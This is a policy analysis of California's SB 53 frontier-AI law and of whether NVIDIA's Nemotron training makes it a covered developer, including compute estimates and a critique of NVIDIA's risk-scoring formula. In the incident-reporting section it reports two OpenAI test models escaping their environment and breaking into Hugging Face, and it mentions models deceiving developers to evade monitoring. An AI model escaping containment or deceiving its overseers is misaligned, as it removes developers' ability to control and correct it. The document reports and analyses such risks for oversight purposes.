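# NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment and California's SB 53

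## What SB 53 requires, and of whom

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires companies training the largest AI models to disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Its heaviest requirement is that developers with large revenues publish and follow a document called a frontier AI framework.

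NVIDIA, the chip company, also trains its own Nemotron language models and has a voluntary safety document, the Frontier AI Risk Assessment. No NVIDIA framework under SB 53 has been found in the public record. Whether the law requires one depends on whether NVIDIA has trained, or begun to train, a model whose training takes more than 10^26 computational operations.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out in training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one multiplication or addition of two numbers with a decimal point. It is a count, not a speed. Some developers publish the figure for their models and many do not, but outsiders can estimate it if they know how large the model is and how much text it trained on. For most language models the standard approximation is

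C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 is a sum. Each parameter costs about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works backwards through the model to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 10^25 operations. Some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these N is the active fraction, not the total.

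### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) identifies the companies it covers through a chain of definitions in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The chain starts with the foundation model, a model with broad training data, general-purpose output and a wide range of possible tasks. A system that only reads X-rays would not qualify, however much computation it took. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training used a quantity of computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". What the model can do plays no part in this test. (NVIDIA's own document uses the phrase "frontier model" in a different sense.)

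A frontier developer is a person or company that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it, so a frontier developer with little revenue of its own can count as large because of its affiliates' revenue.

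How the law counts operations can determine whether a model near the threshold is covered. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards the model for outputs that score well. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its main run would become a frontier model if another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning brought the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The threshold applies to each model separately, so a company with ten unrelated models of 2 × 10^25 operations each stays below it. An operation on 4-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, because the law does not adjust for numerical precision.

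The definition of a frontier model does not mention computation used for abandoned trial runs or for generating training data with another model. It is also unclear how the definition applies to companies that build on another company's model. "The original training run" could include the first company's computation, in which case even a modestly fine-tuned version would count as the second company's frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a company that adds a little training to another firm's very large model probably does not qualify.

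The definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who has "initiated" training and "intends to use" enough computing power, so a company can become one on the first day of a run, long before the model exists. The law doesn't specify how many days the company then has to publish a framework. A company might argue that it has nothing to publish yet, since a framework must apply to its frontier models and the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the computing threshold. That argument looks weak because it would give the words about starting a run little effect, and the act requires courts to construe it liberally.

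A company with $50 billion in annual revenue is not a frontier developer if its largest model took 10^25 operations, including later fine-tuning, and it has no larger run under way. That model is a foundation model, but it used only a tenth of the computation that would make it a frontier model. The company's revenue doesn't matter, because a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer. It therefore does not have to produce a framework or a transparency report. If it starts a run that it plans to take to 2 × 10^26 operations, it immediately becomes a large frontier developer. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model of 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it has lighter duties and does not have to produce a framework.

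The legislature knew that this design would leave some models out. It found that foundation models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation. Late amendments also narrowed the bill's scope by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

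### What every frontier developer owes

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The developer may put all this in a model card, the technical description that usually accompanies a release. "Deploy" covers making a model available to third parties for use, modification or copying, so posting a model's weights for anyone to download normally counts.

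It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
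- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Most of these require that somebody has already been harmed, which left a gap in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, says the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. A company can be a frontier developer from the start of a training run, but most of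 its public duties begin only when it releases a model.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They also may not retaliate when employees who work on these risks report a danger or a violation, and they must tell those employees their rights.

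SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information already public elsewhere in a similar form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

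### What only a large frontier developer owes

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it clearly and conspicuously on its website, and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, which section 22757.12(a) numbers as follows:

1. building national and international standards, and industry best practice, into the framework;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
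3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including how the company decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights against tampering or theft;
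8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance that makes sure the company carries these processes out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The company must address each topic on the list but decides what to say about it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with the risks. A company could meet item 5 by describing very modest outside testing. The stronger constraint is the duty to comply, since a company that departs from its own published framework breaks the law even if nobody could have forced it to make that commitment.

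The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Its transparency reports must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments for the model, their results, the part that outside evaluators played, and the other steps it took under the framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets in writing, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also give employees who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. (The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists an internal reporting channel as a duty of all frontier developers, but the enacted text places it on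 large ones only.)

Developers must publish the framework and the transparency reports. The summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law, so the lack of a public copy does not show that a company failed to send them. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must generally describe what it removed and why. The redaction clause does not let it withhold the whole framework.

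### Penalties and enforcement

Section 22757.15 sets out the penalties, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full enacted text. A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

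Section 22757.15 sets penalties only for large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no penalty under that section. Members of the public cannot sue over a missing framework, although the whistleblower provisions let employees sue over retaliation.

### Whether the definitions have changed

As of early December 2026, no amendment to the definitions in section 22757.11 has been found. In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system for registering and accrediting AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they do not require any developer to undergo an audit. On 18 September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requested recommendations on stronger safety laws, including independent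 checks on frameworks and a wider definition of critical safety incidents, but it did not change any definition itself.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds a proposal to cut the 15-day reporting window to 48 hours. Taken literally, baseline standards for "all AI companies" would reach firms that train models with far fewer than 10^26 operations. "None of it is law yet", Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Legislators could not introduce bills before 7 December.

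Federal action could matter more, because SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it. So far, the attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order of December 2025, a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, "none of them a statute" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws survive. The question was still in dispute on 2 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption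 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can't change the definitions itself. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the scope by regulation, but the legislature removed that power. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the choice of covered companies among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

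When making its recommendations, the department must consider similar federal and international thresholds, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. It must also aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. The present test is hard for outsiders to apply, because they can do so only when a company publishes its training compute or enough detail to estimate it.

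## How NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment works

NVIDIA published its Frontier AI Risk Assessment (the Assessment) after it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that sixteen other companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the pledge, in which signatories agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them and give examples. It was also to describe how the company would keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed one. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

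The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) says that more signatories were added on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) named them as NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. The Paris summit opened three days later, and NVIDIA probably missed that deadline for publishing a safety policy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of these policies. One undated copy of the list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes a draft framework from xAI whose file name is dated 20 February 2025, but puts NVIDIA among the signatories that had published nothing. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts the Assessment among twelve published policies. Unless METR was slow to notice it, the Assessment was published between late February and the end of March.

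The current copy of *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) is marked as applicable from August 2025. NVIDIA may have revised the document that summer, or it may only have set a date for it to take effect. No earlier copy has been found, but METR's March report quotes three passages, on access to model weights, fine-tuning and updates, that match the current text word for word and appear on the same pages. A later copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows updates to OpenAI's and xAI's documents but none to NVIDIA's, although METR may have made that copy before August. A large revision seems unlikely, but smaller changes elsewhere in the text are possible.

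### NVIDIA's definition of a frontier model

The Assessment defines a frontier model as a powerful general-purpose model that can do many kinds of work not specified in advance and that surpasses "the most advanced models currently in existence". The Seoul commitments use nearly the same words but cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A new model that only matched the best existing models would therefore count as frontier AI under the Seoul commitments but not under the Assessment. Neither definition mentions training compute, which SB 53 uses as its test.

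NVIDIA states in the abstract that it has no frontier models under development. Given the definition, this means only that NVIDIA was not trying to build a model better than every existing one, and it doesn't show how much computation NVIDIA's training runs use. NVIDIA adds that it can apply its existing risk process to its advanced models and look for emerging capabilities. That process covers the company's AI products in general, from shop cameras to language models, with added provisions for frontier models.

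### The preliminary assessment

NVIDIA starts with a preliminary risk assessment at the design stage. It gives separate scores, each from 1 to 5, for what the model is for, what it can do and how independently it acts. The highest becomes the model risk (MR) score, which determines how much scrutiny the product gets. The attributes below are examples from NVIDIA, which describes the list as incomplete. An inference API is an online service that returns a model's output, and an agent is a system that takes actions.

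| MR score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendation, machine translation | Inference API | Engineers document evaluation results |
| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning, text generation | Deterministic agent | Engineers document evaluation results |
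| 3 | Healthcare, robotics, transportation, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document mitigations and results, with periodic review |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment and approval by a business unit leader |
| 5 | None listed | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |

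A product's overall score is its highest attribute score, so a single attribute can determine it. Software that detects objects in a shop scores 1 for use and 1 for capability. If it acts as an autonomous agent without anyone's approval, it scores 5 for autonomy and 5 overall, the same as a frontier model. If NVIDIA moves a product from transportation to defence, its score rises from 3 to 4 and a business unit leader must approve the new version before release.

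The table is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model. "Text generation" scores 2, "a wide variety of distinct capabilities" scores 4 and "a wide variety of undefined capabilities" scores 5, but NVIDIA doesn't explain how to tell distinct capabilities from undefined ones. The Assessment treats the top capability score as the threshold for frontier models, but a chatbot well behind the best can also perform tasks that nobody listed in advance. The Assessment doesn't give a score for any Nemotron model. It describes the committee at the top level as independent, but NVIDIA's example is its own AI ethics committee.

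Simkin and colleagues concede that such a simple method has reliability problems, but they believe the three factors are a better proxy for risk than compute thresholds. They cite an industry brief for this and give no argument of their own. There is a reasonable case for their view, since a small model that designs molecules may be more dangerous than a much larger one that translates documents, and the same object detector can do far more damage in an operating theatre than in a shop. But NVIDIA scores its own products at the design stage, before anyone can test what a model can do, and the categories leave room for judgment. A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, and outsiders can sometimes check it, so a compute threshold may be the better way to decide who has to comply with a law, even if it is a cruder measure of danger.

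The Assessment says that ordinary mitigations should not lower an MR score, so the perception software of a self-driving vehicle stays at 3 even if it works perfectly and has backups. This seems to conflict with its statement that restrictions on use can lower the score. For example, NVIDIA could take a model from 5 to 4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and then technically preventing its use outside them. The two statements are compatible if a filter on a general-purpose model counts as a mitigation and a lock that confines the model to one task counts as a restriction. The distinction matters because a drop from 5 to 4 moves the decision from the committee to a business unit leader. It is hard to see how NVIDIA could keep a lock on use in place for a model whose weights anyone can download and modify.

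### The detailed assessment and its formula

The detailed risk assessment has five parts: specifying the use case, identifying hazards, analysing the risk of each, mitigating it, and evaluating the remaining risk. NVIDIA ties these to its development process, in which every design stage has a matching test stage. Engineers describe the conditions in which the product should work, known as its operational design domain, and build their test data around them. An open-ended model has no such defined domain, which is why Simkin and colleagues consider frontier models hard to assess. NVIDIA repeats the assessment when, for example, it significantly modifies a component or a severe hazard occurs, and it records the results in the model card.

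Each hazard gets a score:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 (very low probability) | 2 (low) or 3 (medium) | 4 (high) |
| Duration | 0.5 (transient) | 1 (intermittent) | 2 (permanent) |
| Speed of onset | 0.5 (gradual) | 1 (rapid) | 2 (instantaneous) |
| Detectability | 0.5 (easy to detect) | 1 (hard to detect) | 2 (latent fault) |
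| Predictability | 0.5 (localized) | 1 (uniform) | 2 (random) |

The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

NVIDIA illustrates the method with a model that spreads disinformation in response to hostile prompts. It gives a starting score of 49 and applies three controls to reduce it to 5, but doesn't show the values in between. Using the values in the table, a similar hazard that is frequent, permanent, instantaneous, latent and uniform would score 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48. Suppose a filter that blocks toxic prompts cuts the frequency from 4 to 1, a limit on the number of requests slows the onset from 2 to 0.5, and a hidden watermark in the output improves detectability from 2 to 1. The new score is 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5. This result depends heavily on the filter. If the filter only cut the frequency to 3, the score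 would be 15. NVIDIA doesn't describe how engineers should measure the size of the improvement.

The sample score of 49 cannot come from NVIDIA's table. Each bracket can only equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. With a frequency of 4, the two brackets would have to multiply to 12.25, which no pair of those values does. With a frequency of 3, their product would have to exceed its maximum of 16. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. NVIDIA may have meant the figure only as an illustration or taken it from an older scale.

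A more serious weakness is that the formula doesn't measure how many people a hazard would hurt or how badly. "Severity" here means only how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins, and "localized" is a grade of predictability rather than of area. A very unlikely event that killed thousands of people could score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A frequent, sudden and random glitch that passed quickly and was easy to spot would score 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 25. Simkin and colleagues write that exact scores offer little insight and that the comparison between risks is what matters, but in this case the formula ranks the glitch above the deaths of thousands. It may work for ordinary product faults of similar size, but it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

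The Assessment also doesn't say what score is too high. It links the MR score to a "maximum permissible harm" but gives no maximum, so the formula alone would not determine whether NVIDIA could release a product with a residual risk of 5 or 50.

### Hazards and controls

For most products, engineers consult a repository of hazards that NVIDIA compiled from stakeholders, market data and public databases of AI incidents. Since a frontier model may have dangers that nobody has recorded yet, NVIDIA says it will stress-test such models against extreme but plausible scenarios. It names four hazards that they may present:

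- cyber offence, such as finding or exploiting weaknesses in computer systems;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation and influence operations;
- discrimination at scale.

NVIDIA has no separate hazard category for loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and evades oversight, although autonomy does raise the MR score. Several other companies' policies cover autonomous replication or deceptive behaviour, according to METR's March report.

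NVIDIA makes few firm promises about controls. Simkin and colleagues consider it infeasible to assign a specific control to each risk across so many products, so engineering teams choose their own, with more oversight for riskier models. The clearest commitments concern models that show frontier capabilities before release. NVIDIA "will initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" and ensure rigorous security, though the word "initially" leaves it free to release the weights later. It also says it will restrict people from freely fine-tuning frontier models without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, its tool for adapting models. Both commitments apply only if NVIDIA has a frontier model, and it says it is not developing one.

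Most of the other controls are available tools or steps that NVIDIA could take, grouped by the term in the formula that they would lower. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source safety layer for language models, reduces the frequency of a hazard. It can check a user's prompt and the model's retrieved documents, tool calls and answer. Filtering the training data also reduces frequency, and NVIDIA says it removes known images of child sexual abuse. Hidden watermarks may make AI-generated content easier to detect, while the companies that build on NVIDIA's models decide whether to add visible ones. Licence terms and limits on a model's autonomy can make hazards more predictable.

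NVIDIA's measures for slowing a hazard down include human approval of high-stakes decisions, identity checks on heavy users, limits on requests and a gradual release. The company could shorten a hazard by going back to an earlier version of the model or withdrawing access. Removing the model from the market completely is a last resort that "can be considered". Many of these measures work only while NVIDIA or a customer runs the model as a service, because a company cannot limit requests to a copy on someone else's computer or take that copy back. The Assessment says that there are fewer ways to mitigate the risks of downloadable models, but it doesn't require a stricter test before NVIDIA releases the weights.

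### Testing

NVIDIA combines public benchmarks, human red-teaming and automated scanning. The benchmarks include TruthfulQA for false statements, BBQ and BOLD for bias, and WMDP for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Simkin and colleagues admit that few public benchmarks target frontier risks directly, and they set no pass mark for any test. Some of the tests they suggest are still ideas. MBPP, a coding benchmark, "would need adaptation" before it could test for malicious code, and MoleculeNet, a chemistry benchmark, "could be repurposed" to check whether a model can generate toxic compounds.

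In red-teaming, human experts try to make a model produce harmful output and probe each of its guardrails separately. Garak, an open-source scanner that NVIDIA runs and supports, automates part of this work. It collects known techniques for exploiting language models, tries them on a model and reports where the model is vulnerable. It can try many more attacks than people can by hand, and engineers can rerun it whenever the model changes. NVIDIA describes Garak as a "highest-priority assessment of models before release", which makes it one of the few tests the document presents as existing practice. Garak scans for known weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

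The rigour of testing also depends on the stage of development. NVIDIA suggests that 50% statistical confidence is enough to see general trends while a model is changing quickly, but that results for the model card should reach 95–99%. These percentages are not the probability that the model is safe.

### Governance

NVIDIA adapts its oversight to each product instead of using one rigid procedure for all its models. Separate risk-management teams have the authority to intervene in development timelines, launch decisions and strategic planning, and the company has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". NVIDIA also reviews models and interviews engineers, who may notice warning signs that formal tests miss. These measures could give the risk teams real power, but the Assessment doesn't name a responsible executive, specify what would trigger a pause or explain what happens if a risk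 team and a product team disagree. It also doesn't commit NVIDIA to an outside audit. The company promises to review and update the framework regularly but doesn't set an interval.

### How outsiders rate the document

METR checked the policies of twelve companies in March 2025 for nine common elements and found three of them in NVIDIA's: security for model weights, mitigations at deployment, and a policy on updates. It did not find capability thresholds or conditions for halting development or deployment. These omissions are substantial, because thresholds for intolerable risk and a promise to stop if mitigations failed were among the main things the Seoul commitments asked for. The MR score is no substitute, because it determines who must approve a product but not when approval must be refused. METR also did not credit NVIDIA with accountability, which it defines as both internal and external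 oversight. The Assessment has approval rules, but all of its oversight is internal. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still includes NVIDIA among the twelve companies with published policies.

SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, made a more detailed comparison in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the strictness of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores.

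All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which fits the Assessment's lack of a maximum score. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and only G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a similar role. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used discretionary language for important decisions such as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company has kept its word. They caution that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does, and that their scores involve subjective judgment and measure the presence of commitments, not their quality.

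## Whether Nemotron training makes NVIDIA a large frontier developer

NVIDIA easily passes the $500 million revenue test, which for 2026 depends on revenue in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* reports that NVIDIA made over $100 billion that year from Singapore alone. That figure is second-hand, but NVIDIA would still pass the test if it were 100 times too high.

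The harder question is whether NVIDIA meets the compute test of 10^26 operations, which depends on its own training of the Nemotron models. Selling chips to companies that train models above that threshold doesn't count, because the customer does the training. NVIDIA's investments don't count either. It has put $30 billion into OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Nemotron 3.5 Just Launched*, but owning a stake in a company is not the same as controlling it. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliates but not their training compute, so OpenAI's training wouldn't count even if OpenAI were an affiliate.

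### An estimate for Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nemotron 3 Ultra, released on 4 June 2026, is the largest Nemotron model so far. According to NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token, and its pre-training (the main training run) used 20 trillion tokens. The model card (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a corpus of only 14.8 trillion tokens, so the model was probably trained on some of the text more than once. The estimate should still use 20 trillion, because processing a token a second time takes as much computation as the first.

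The model card doesn't state the training compute, and no independent estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, has come to light. The standard approximation, six operations per active parameter per token, gives

6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10^24 operations

The estimated training compute is 6.6% of the statutory threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach the threshold with a model of 55 billion active parameters, NVIDIA would have needed about 303 trillion training tokens, roughly 15 times as many as it used. The parameter and token counts are NVIDIA's own.

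The formula is approximate. It omits some of the computation a model uses to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. This matters most in the stage after pre-training in which NVIDIA extended Ultra's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, to a million tokens. Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, which can raise the count from six operations per parameter to about eight. That would bring Ultra's main run to 8.8 × 10^24 operations. SB 53 doesn't say whether repeated calculations count, but including them wouldn't change the conclusion here.

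Mistakenly using the total number of parameters would make the estimate ten times too high, at 6.6 × 10^25, which is still below the threshold.

NVIDIA did most of the pre-training in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, which makes training cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of operations. The other Nemotron 3 language models are much smaller. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a reference page from August 2026, lists 12 billion active parameters for Super and 3 billion for Nano. Super would need to train on almost 1,400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

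### Reinforcement learning, teachers and synthetic data

After pre-training, NVIDIA fine-tuned Ultra, applied reinforcement learning and trained it further using specialised teacher models. These later stages also count, but they would have had to use about 9.3 × 10^25 operations, or 14 times as many as pre-training, to cross SB 53's threshold.

In reinforcement learning, generating an answer takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and learning from its score takes about six more. Ultra would therefore have had to generate and learn from about 212 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. NVIDIA's reference page lists about 2 million published reinforcement-learning tasks for the Nemotron family. If Ultra had attempted each task 100 times and generated 50,000 tokens per attempt, the training would have taken 4.4 × 10^24 operations and brought the total to 1.1 × 10^25, or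 11% of the threshold. The number and length of attempts are invented for this example, and the actual compute used for Ultra's reinforcement learning is unknown.

The better reading of the law is that both the computing used to write answers during reinforcement learning and the computing used to learn from them count. The law refers to reinforcement learning without dividing it into parts, and the model can't learn from answers it hasn't written. A company might still argue that only the learning counts, and NVIDIA could at least measure the two separately, because it ran them on separate chips.

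NVIDIA trained more than ten teacher models, each for a particular kind of work, and used them to guide Ultra token by token as it generated its own answers. The computation used to run the teachers at this stage probably counts towards Ultra's total, because it was part of modifying Ultra. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the computation used to train the teachers also counts. The threshold applies to each model separately, and each teacher is a model itself, which favours excluding their training. But a developer could then move much of its computation into teachers and keep the final model below the threshold, which a court that had to construe the act liberally might not accept.

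The answer is unlikely to matter for Ultra. Even if NVIDIA had trained 14 teachers, each with as much compute as Ultra's pre-training, the combined total would be 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. The real teachers almost certainly took far less compute, since developers usually make such specialists by giving an existing model some extra training.

Synthetic data, which is text generated by other models for use in training, poses a similar problem. One of Ultra's datasets contains about 390 billion tokens of web text translated by Qwen3-30B-A3B, an outside model with about 3 billion active parameters. Generating that text takes around 2.3 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.05% of Ultra's pre-training compute. NVIDIA also used many other models to generate data, some of them much larger, and the model card doesn't list the size of every dataset. The total compute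 is therefore unknown, though this example suggests it was small.

The statute's wording suggests that the computation other companies used to train those generators does not count, because it refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Counting it would change the analysis, since NVIDIA's model card names GPT-5.5 among the sources of its synthetic data. But if OpenAI's training compute counted towards Ultra, a small model could likewise become a frontier model because of a few purchased examples.

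To see whether 4-bit training was harming the model, NVIDIA also branched off from the main run at three points and continued each branch for 74 billion tokens at higher precision. Together, these branches took about 7 × 10^22 operations, or 1% of the main run. The law doesn't mention experiments of this kind. They are too small to affect the result at NVIDIA's present scale, but a developer whose main run took 9.9 × 10^25 operations would need to know whether they count.

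The model card credits some synthetic mathematics data to "Nemotron 5.5", which doesn't appear in NVIDIA's list of Nemotron models. This may be a mistake for GPT-5.5 or an internal name for something else. An unreleased model could make NVIDIA a frontier developer, but a name with no stated size is very weak evidence that such a model exists.

On the public figures, then, Ultra is very probably not a frontier model under SB 53, and neither are its smaller relatives.

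### Models with more than one developer

Some earlier Nemotron models were adapted from Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Like any company that builds on another's model, NVIDIA probably doesn't have to count the computation Meta used to train Llama towards its own total.

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Even if all of them counted toward NVIDIA's total, the company would have to add another 6.4 × 10^25 to reach 10^26, almost ten times the estimate for Ultra's pre-training. The Llama-based models therefore show a problem with the law's wording, but it has little bearing on whether NVIDIA is covered.

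It is harder to tell whether training a model jointly with another company would make NVIDIA a large frontier developer. In March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that would share data and expertise. For its first project, NVIDIA and the French company Mistral AI would develop a base model together and train it on NVIDIA's DGX Cloud service. The model would be the foundation for Nemotron 4.

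SB 53 doesn't say how to count a joint run. Suppose the two companies used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and each was responsible for half. If each counts only its own 6 × 10^25, neither is a frontier developer, even though together they have produced a frontier model. If each is treated as having "trained" the whole model, both are frontier developers. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, since under the first, companies could avoid its duties by sharing the work. But the phrase "the person has used" gives some support to the first.

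Whether the computation counts as NVIDIA's could also depend on the facts of this partnership. NVIDIA described itself as a codeveloper of the model and planned to build its own products on it, whereas only providing a cloud service to Mistral would not make it a developer. If NVIDIA also ran the training and paid for it, it could hardly claim that the computation was somebody else's. It isn't clear how much of the plan was carried out. By December, NVIDIA was describing the coalition's contribution to Nemotron 4 as data, expertise and domain intelligence, and Tom's Hardware listed Mistral among several partners while suggesting that the arrangement was not quite co-authorship.

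### Nemotron 4

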